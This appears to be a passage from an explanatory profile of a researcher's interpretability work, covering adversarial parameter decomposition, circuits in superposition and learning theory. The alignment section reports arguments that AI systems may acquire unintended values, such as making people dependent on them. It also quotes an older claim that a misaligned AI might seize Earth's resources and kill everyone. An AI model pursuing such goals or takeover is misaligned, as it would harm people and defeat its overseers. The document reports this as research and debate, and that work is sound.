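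The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model completed word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. On memorised historical quotations, the rate fell to 16.1%, compared with 60% for an existing method that needs examples of what to forget. The model kept 95 to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, but only 74 to 86% on recalling facts and 66 to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

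Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on narrowly used directions, or that the model has memorised the sums. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. A simpler edit that ignores curvature and removes the matrices' weakest directions did about as well on this model, reducing recitation to 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations. The curvature-based edit had a clearer advantage on a smaller language model's quotations and on an image classifier.

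### Decomposing a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) applied parameter decomposition to a whole language model. Oliver Clive-Griffin and Sharkey were the other core contributors. The new method is called adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, abbreviated VPD because the initials APD were taken.

With thousands of subcomponents, random masks test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations and may miss the few that ruin the output. VPD therefore adds an adversary, which was Bushnaq's idea. The adversary starts from a set of masks, each between g and 1, and uses gradients to adjust them step by step within that range, making the output differ as much as possible from the original. If a subcomponent's g is 1, its mask stays at 1. To reduce the difference in output, training then has to change the subcomponents or raise some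 values of g.

Bushnaq also developed a penalty on subcomponents that the model needs too often. Two unrelated mechanisms sometimes fit into one rank-one matrix, and this penalty makes the method more likely to separate them.

The team trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text. They left the matrices that convert words to activations and back intact, and divided the other 24, which hold about 28 million parameters, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of these ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them, or about 2%, to process one token (a word or part of a word).

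The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text. The loss was 2.72 with every subcomponent switched on, 2.84 with random masks, and between 2.94 and 3.02 when the team kept only subcomponents whose g was above a threshold. These gaps are larger than they look, because a model improves very slowly late in training. The original had reached 2.84 after 27% of its training, and 3.02 after only 8%.

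With enough steps of adjusting the masks, an adversary can still break the decomposition by finding combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that matter a great deal. After 20 steps, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 (it is zero for identical predictions). It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320.

Bushnaq and colleagues think they can improve on this, but they don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can also exploit random interference from parts the model isn't using. They don't know how much robustness is enough. This is a serious gap because the method is supposed to let researchers combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model. That works only if the parts that explain one input can stay switched on without disturbing another.

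The team also compared VPD with transcoders, which replace a layer's computation with a wider one in which few units are active at a time. VPD reproduced the model's behaviour better for a given number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the team trained the methods towards the same goal. VPD's resistance to splitting seems better supported, because the number of subcomponents in use stayed about the same when the researchers raised the number available from half to four times the usual amount.

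VPD also works on attention layers, which move information between tokens and have been difficult for other methods. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and the team found computations spread across them. For example, one pair of subcomponents directs attention to recent tokens in most heads of the second layer. Both are active on more than 96% of tokens, so VPD can find frequently used mechanisms as well as rare ones, but it could not separate two that are always active together.

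### How the model predicts "her"

After the words "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out why, the team searched for the subcomponents needed for this one prediction, again with an adversary, and found 150. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each one influences the others.

The strongest path starts at "princess", where two subcomponents in the first layer respond to the word and produce a signal that it is female. In the last layer, attention carries this signal forward to "lost", where another subcomponent raises the probability of "her". Removing that last subcomponent changes the model's top prediction to "his". The subcomponents that direct the attention step are active on almost every token and generally attend to the previous one, so this step is not specific to gender.

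The next strongest path starts at "lost". Subcomponents in the first layer detect the verb, and two in the third layer respond by making pronouns such as "her" more likely. This path therefore contributes the kind of word, and the earlier one contributes the gender.

When the researchers searched without random masks or an adversary, they found only six subcomponents, which belong almost exactly to these two paths. Keeping only those six raised the probability of "her" to 0.895, and applying random masks to the rest raised it to 0.969. But the six do not fully explain the prediction, because an adversary manipulating the rest could push the probability below 0.0005. With the 150 subcomponents, the adversary could only reduce it to 0.443.

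The six are enough to produce "her", but they leave out the parts that hold back other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in much existing research on circuits, because it rarely uses an adversary. They did not try to explain all 150.

Predicting "his" after "The prince lost" required 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the "princess" circuit. A search without an adversary again found six. When the team ran the "princess" sentence with only those six, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts "his" by default unless a female signal overrides it.

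Even a complete graph of this kind would show only how strongly one part influences another on a particular input. It would not include the rule that connects them, so nobody could calculate the output from the graph alone, and the graph would therefore not be the model's algorithm.

Another open problem is how to group subcomponents that belong to one larger mechanism. The team's procedure groups those that are important at the same time, but only if they act on the same token. Mayner later found in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* that grouping by joint importance recovered the known mechanisms of 20 small networks almost perfectly. This method also beat the alternatives on the 67-million-parameter model, where the true grouping is unknown.

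### Editing and fine-tuning

If subcomponents are real parts of the model, changing one should have a predictable effect. The team found one that responds to the start of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its output so that the model would predict "o", completing a surprised face. This worked without any training. However, LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small matrices to the existing weights, did better with 947 examples and had fewer side effects. The team had also chosen this task because the model seemed to have dedicated subcomponents for it.

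In June 2026, Bushnaq took this further in an exploratory project for a company hackathon, trying to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. Bushnaq began with 16 subcomponents related to German and trained only one number for each, which controls its strength. The AI agent running the experiments had instructions to preserve English, with no mention of other languages, and both this method and LoRA often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian as well.

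Bushnaq then read the automatically generated labels of the 16 subcomponents. Most were about foreign languages in general, and only one was about German alone. Training only the strength of that subcomponent made the model's German predictions as bad as guessing uniformly among all tokens, with little damage to English. This training took about four tokens of German text, compared with 32 for LoRA. The best solution reversed the subcomponent's sign. French and Spanish predictions were almost unaffected, but Italian predictions still got worse, apparently because the subcomponent was not purely German.

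Bushnaq called the comparison cheating in a sense, because the decomposition had already used plenty of German text, so the saving in data is less impressive. The more useful result is that the labels helped Bushnaq find the cause of an unwanted side effect and mostly fix it. That result comes from one task on a small model, and Bushnaq did not test whether a sparse autoencoder could have done the same.

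### Are neurons already good enough?

The case for learning new pieces depends partly on the belief that a network's own units are hard to understand. According to Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of the May 2026 work, neurons and attention heads often have no clear role. However, Bushnaq and colleagues cite work in which the research lab Transluce argues that neurons give a more compact description of a network's computations than researchers had thought.

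If that is right, researchers may already have a usable decomposition of much of the network. A neuron's incoming weights form a row of one weight matrix, and its outgoing weights form a column of the next. Each row or column is a rank-one piece, and these pieces sum exactly to the original matrices. Researchers would have less reason to use computing time to learn other pieces for these layers.

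The argument does not cover attention layers, which have no such neurons and where VPD has found computations that span several heads. Neurons with clear individual roles can also be part of a shared computation. In the earlier example, ten neurons together approximate x², and someone could understand each neuron without recognizing this.

Learned subcomponents might also give a shorter description. The 67-million-parameter model has 12,288 neurons, or 24,576 rank-one pieces before counting attention, while VPD uses fewer than 10,000 for all 24 matrices. But like neurons, some subcomponents respond to unrelated things. One of those that carry the female signal from "princess" is also active in scientific text. A fairer comparison would apply the same adversary to the neurons and count how many the model needs for each token.

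## Theory and arguments about alignment on LessWrong

Bushnaq publishes much of the theory behind this work on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post and debate early ideas. Bushnaq's profile there reads "AI notkilleveryoneism researcher"; "notkilleveryoneism" is a joking name for the part of AI safety concerned with human extinction. Bushnaq also states on the profile that the account is personal and that Bushnaq has signed no contracts or agreements whose existence must be kept secret. An ordinary confidentiality clause could still apply.

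Bushnaq posts proof sketches and open questions as well as finished research, and has kept a "shortform" page for brief notes since July 2024. Many of Bushnaq's most developed arguments are in long comments under other people's posts. In an early comment, Bushnaq objected that a formula for the breadth of a peak seemed to give the opposite of the right answer, and mentioned hoping to join AI Safety Camp the next month. A later comment discusses directions in a model that seem to respond to unrelated things. Bushnaq imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. Entropy rises when a system gets warmer, but also when two gases mix, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the direction stands for several concepts at once.

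### How many circuits fit in a network

Parameter decomposition splits a network into separate mechanisms, so it matters how many mechanisms a network can hold. In *Circuits in Superposition* (October 2024), Bushnaq and Jake Mendel started from many small networks, each with its own task, and worked out how to build one large network that can do all the tasks, as long as only a few come up at once.

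Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and each task needs a circuit 10 neurons wide. If the circuits share no neurons, only 100 fit. But the matrix connecting two such layers has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 weights, and each circuit needs only 10 × 10 = 100, so there are enough weights for about 10,000 circuits. To fit more than 100, circuits have to share neurons. Bushnaq and Mendel's construction copies each neuron of a small circuit onto several neurons of the large network and averages the copies, so a few conflicting signals have little effect.

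Bushnaq and Mendel concluded that even with superposition, a network cannot carry out more distinct operations than it has parameters, because each operation takes a minimum number of bits to specify and the parameters can hold only so many. In their construction, the large network's parameters are the sum of the small networks' parameters. If real networks share this property, a method such as APD could recover the parts, but Bushnaq and Mendel warned that real networks probably don't work exactly this way.

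Noise keeps the true number below the ceiling, and the first post contained a mistake about the noise, which a reader calculated would grow too much from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (June 2025), by Bushnaq and Linda Linsefors, corrected the calculation and changed the construction. The noise grows because an idle circuit's weights still pass on any noise that reaches them. With T circuits of width d in a layer of width D, and nothing to suppress the noise, errors grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. For 1,000 circuits in the example above, the factor is √10, so errors are a thousand times larger after six layers.

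In the new construction, two small neurons never share more than one large neuron, and which small neurons share a large one changes at every layer. A neuron whose circuits are all idle stays off as long as the noise is small, so noise can get through only at neurons that an active circuit needs. The typical error, relative to the signal, is then about √(zTd²/D²), where z is the number of circuits active at once, and it builds up slowly with depth. With one circuit active out of 10,000, the error would be about 1, as large as the signal. With one active out of 1,000, it would be about 0.3. Keeping the error small for every circuit on every input lowers the maximum number of circuits to roughly D²/(z²d²). With five circuits active, that is 400 instead of 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that the theory does not fix.

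The first post's main conclusion still holds, since capacity still grows with the number of weights, so doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples the number of circuits it can run. The number of features it can store, by contrast, grows exponentially with width, and people thinking of that number tend to expect far too much of computation in superposition.

Constructions of this kind generally rely on most weights being negligible, as *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes, so it matters whether training produces such weights. When Linsefors trained toy models with one layer of computation, the circuits were not confined to a few neurons. They became confined to a few when she added noise to the inputs to imitate what a later layer receives. She called this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that single-layer experiments can miss the main constraint.

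In *Rotations in Superposition* (December 2025), Linsefors and Bushnaq tested the theory by setting a network's weights by hand. Each circuit was four neurons wide and had to rotate a pair of numbers by a fixed angle, six times in a row, whenever an on-off signal was 1. They had first tried plain rotations, but a rotation passes on small noise at full strength, which broke one of the theory's assumptions. They therefore used two of the four neurons to remove noise from the on-off signal at each layer, turning values near 0 into 0 and values near 1 into 1.

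Their layers had 1,000 neurons, enough for 250 circuits side by side, and enough weights for 62,500 circuits, but even 500 were hard to achieve. Once noise switched on circuits that should have been idle, the errors grew quickly. In the comments, one of the two wrote that the construction worked when T(d/D)² was below 0.004. For this network, that means 250 circuits, the same number that fit side by side. If the same threshold held for 10,000 neurons, it would allow 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as fit side by side. The experiment is therefore compatible with the theory, but the benefit may appear only in networks much wider than they could run on a laptop. A reader who suggested using more neurons for the on-off signals later found a construction with no error when only one circuit is active.

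Real models may not come near the limit. Bushnaq reported very early results from decomposing models such as GPT-2 Small, which rarely seemed to have even as many rank-one pieces as neurons in a layer. Having fewer circuits to understand would make interpretability easier, but a decomposition that wrongly merges mechanisms would also give a low count. A low count would also leave open how language models memorise so much. Linsefors and Bushnaq speculated that many facts share a circuit. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so one general lookup could serve both. In July 2026, Bushnaq and others challenged readers to write weights by hand that memorise sequences efficiently.

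### Does training favour short programs?

Most of the ways a large network could fit its training data would fail on new data. Bushnaq draws on algorithmic information theory to explain why training tends to find the better ones. This theory measures the complexity of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. It also describes an ideal but uncomputable predictor called Solomonoff induction. In the version Bushnaq uses, the predictor starts by giving equal weight to all programs of some large fixed length, then shifts weight towards those that predict the data well.

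This rule ends up favouring short programs, although it has no explicit preference for simplicity. A program that needs only 100 bits can fill the remaining length with useless padding, so it appears in about 1,000 times as many versions as one that needs 110. Degeneracy could play the same role in neural networks, because a function with a smaller learning coefficient (the λ of singular learning theory) takes up more of the parameter space.

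In *Proof idea*, from February 2025, Bushnaq sketched a proof that an idealised form of learning on transformers is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited time and memory. Bushnaq later added that the sketch contained many mistakes and that a newer post had replaced it. That post, *From SLT to AIT* (2025), came out in September and proves something more modest. A learner that starts with equal weight on every parameter setting in some region, and updates by Bayes' rule, satisfies

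total error ≤ error of w* + nε + log₂(V/V_ε).

Here n is the number of yes-or-no predictions and w* is any setting of the parameters. V is the volume of the whole region, and V_ε is the volume of the settings whose predictions match those of w* to within ε on every possible input. Errors are in bits. The bound holds because the learner averages over all settings, so the probability it gives the data is at least the share that comes from settings close to w*. If the settings that match a good network to within ε fill a millionth of the region, the last term is about 20 bits. Over 1,000 predictions, the learner's error then exceeds the good network's by at most 0.02 bits per prediction, plus ε.

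Ordinary singular learning theory assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. It has little to say about a classifier that learns from pictures of animals outdoors and then has to recognise animals indoors. Bushnaq's bound covers such cases because it makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. The price is that near-copies have to agree on all inputs, while the standard theory requires only average agreement on the training distribution. This leaves a smaller volume, so the corresponding coefficient should be at least as large as the usual one. (Bushnaq had first written "smaller", and corrected it in a later version of *From SLT to AIT*.)

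The guarantee offers limited protection on unfamiliar inputs because it only limits the total error over the whole sequence, and it assumes a learner that is told the right answer after each prediction. If several networks agree on outdoor pictures and disagree on indoor ones, all 20 bits of extra error could fall on the first indoor pictures. A deployed model with fixed parameters isn't told the right answers, so it can't recover by learning from them.

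Real training is also not Bayesian. The earlier post *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* (2024) raises the objection that gradient descent is a completely different algorithm, because it moves locally from a starting point and never weighs all settings against each other. Bushnaq later added in a comment that if many connections must change together before the loss improves at all, training will not find that solution in any reasonable time. The volume of a solution therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

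Bushnaq has also not settled whether the functions that take up the most volume are simple, in the sense of having short programs. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* denies that the theory explains generalisation at all. Bushnaq thinks a computer with enough time and memory can probably imitate a network using a fixed number of extra bits. The reverse is probably not true of every network, since even a family of polynomials counts as a network under the post's definition.

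Bushnaq tried to prove the converse for transformers that write out their reasoning, but did not succeed. One can store a program in some of a transformer's neurons and silence the unused ones. But silencing a neuron takes a strongly negative bias, so its parameters can't take just any values, and the number of bits needed to specify the transformer's parameters becomes a multiple of the program's length. If the multiple were two, a program 10 bits longer would be about a million times less likely, compared with about a thousand times less likely under Solomonoff induction.

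Vaintrob likes singular learning theory as a model but argues in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* that the finite size and high dimension of real networks limit its practical use. The September bound avoids part of this problem because it holds for any amount of data. However, Bushnaq left open how to estimate the volume for a real network, which is needed to calculate the bound.

### Why alignment may not carry over to new situations

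A bias towards simple solutions would help explain why capable models usually remain capable outside their training data. Bushnaq thinks this bias does much less to keep models aligned outside that data, meaning that they want what their developers want them to want. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, which Bushnaq published on 19 August 2026, gives two main reasons.

One argument is that a training environment is never quite what its designers imagine. Labels are wrong, the code has bugs, and the AI finds strategies nobody considered. General ability improves anyway, because it is useful almost everywhere. A model that trains on Spanish Wikipedia when its designers meant to use weather data still learns something. But mistakes in the training signal for values teach the wrong values. An AI with human-like empathy might wonder whether solving ten million calculus problems is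 a good use of its time, and so lose out to an AI with a stranger goal that fits better with constant focus. A truly aligned AI would also sometimes tell its raters things they don't want to hear. Training could therefore select against aligned AIs even in familiar situations.

The other reason is that capable agents correct their mistakes but not their values. Suppose a model has picked up the false rule that logarithm problems usually have answers starting with 2. When its bridge design fails in a simulated storm, it can trace the failure to the rule and drop it. Now suppose a model has learned to value both seeming nice and making people dependent on it. It may notice the second desire, but it will judge that desire by its other desires, and nothing in the outside world marks it as wrong. Bushnaq compares this to people who learn to control their nerves in an exam, where an adrenaline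 rush no longer helps, but feel no need to stop using condoms just because evolution selected for reproduction.

Bushnaq considers one possible solution, which is that a model might want to have the values its trainers intended. He replies that the trainers would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's decisions. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't specify how cleanly. If a rough version of the desire made a model accept correction, errors in its values could shrink over time, as errors in its abilities do. Bushnaq gives good reasons why this would not happen by default, but no experiments on how hard it would be to achieve.

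The post grew out of a long comment. A reader of that comment agreed that different kinds of training lead to similar abilities but not similar goals, and added that language models probably already have a decent idea of human values because they need one to model the world. The thread also contains the obvious reply, that this knowledge is not connected to the model's actions in the right way, and a suggestion for connecting it. If models could learn from fewer examples, people could check each example more carefully. That would weaken Bushnaq's first argument, which depends on errors in the training signal, but it would help less with long tasks in which the AI acts freely, where designers cannot easily foresee what they are rewarding.

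The comparison with evolution is more doubtful. In the discussion of *Will Capabilities Generalise More*, a commenter argued that AI training is more like a brain's learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Bushnaq had compared AI training to lifetime learning in an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, probably written by early 2024. The brain constantly learns to predict what it will see and hear next, yet people want to listen to Beethoven, not to predict sights and sounds. Bushnaq concluded that training an AI to do something does not generally make it want to do it.

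Bushnaq went much further in the older comment, writing that with current tools, an AI's goals would effectively be a random draw from all possible goals, apart from trivial ones. Most goals do not involve people, so the AI would probably take over the Earth's resources and kill everyone to keep them from interfering. But the brain example doesn't support a random draw. Bushnaq suspected that the drive to predict is a large part of why people like art. If so, training does influence goals, though indirectly. The 2026 post is easier to defend because the AI in its main example ends up with a mixture of intended and unintended values, and the argument does not depend on how the story ends.

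### AI research assistants

Some researchers hope that AI will do much of the work of making AI safe. *Anti-Slop Interventions* warns that a model could produce convincing but sloppy safety measures, which people would adopt while continuing to build more powerful systems. In what was probably a reply, written by March 2025, Bushnaq asked how better models would help safety more than capabilities. People would use them for both, so the gap between the two might stay the same or widen, with less time left to react. Better models might stop people relying on false solutions, but Bushnaq did not think that was worth the extra speed, because people who want reasons for confidence can already find plenty.

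In June 2025, Linsefors reported that the free version of ChatGPT had supplied a proof she needed, while Claude got confused by the same problem. In comments from around autumn 2026, Bushnaq wrote that AI had greatly sped up some of the team's work, especially experiments and well-specified mathematical problems, and guessed that this kind of interpretability gains more than most fields. Bushnaq said agents could somewhat reliably run small investigations with fairly clear goals. Their research taste was still bad, though better than half a year earlier. Writing was hardly faster, because the models explained their thinking poorly, and a growing number of results stayed in Slack threads and private messages. Bushnaq gave no measurements to support these impressions.

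Bushnaq also outlined a plan that depends on such agents. Researchers would split a language model into pieces with parameter decomposition, have agents rewrite each piece as an ordinary computer program, and put the programs back together. They would measure progress by scoring each program on how much of its piece's relevant behaviour it reproduces and how short it is after compression. The team had started on the early layers of Qwen 1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, and more capable agents seemed to do better. One obstacle was that the estimates of which pieces matter on a given input were less accurate than Bushnaq wanted.

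Bushnaq thought it somewhat plausible that the plan would soon succeed on larger models, because agents can work directly on improving both scores. Turning the resulting understanding into a way to align a superintelligence would take much longer, and Bushnaq doubted that the plan would achieve this without a pause in AI development.
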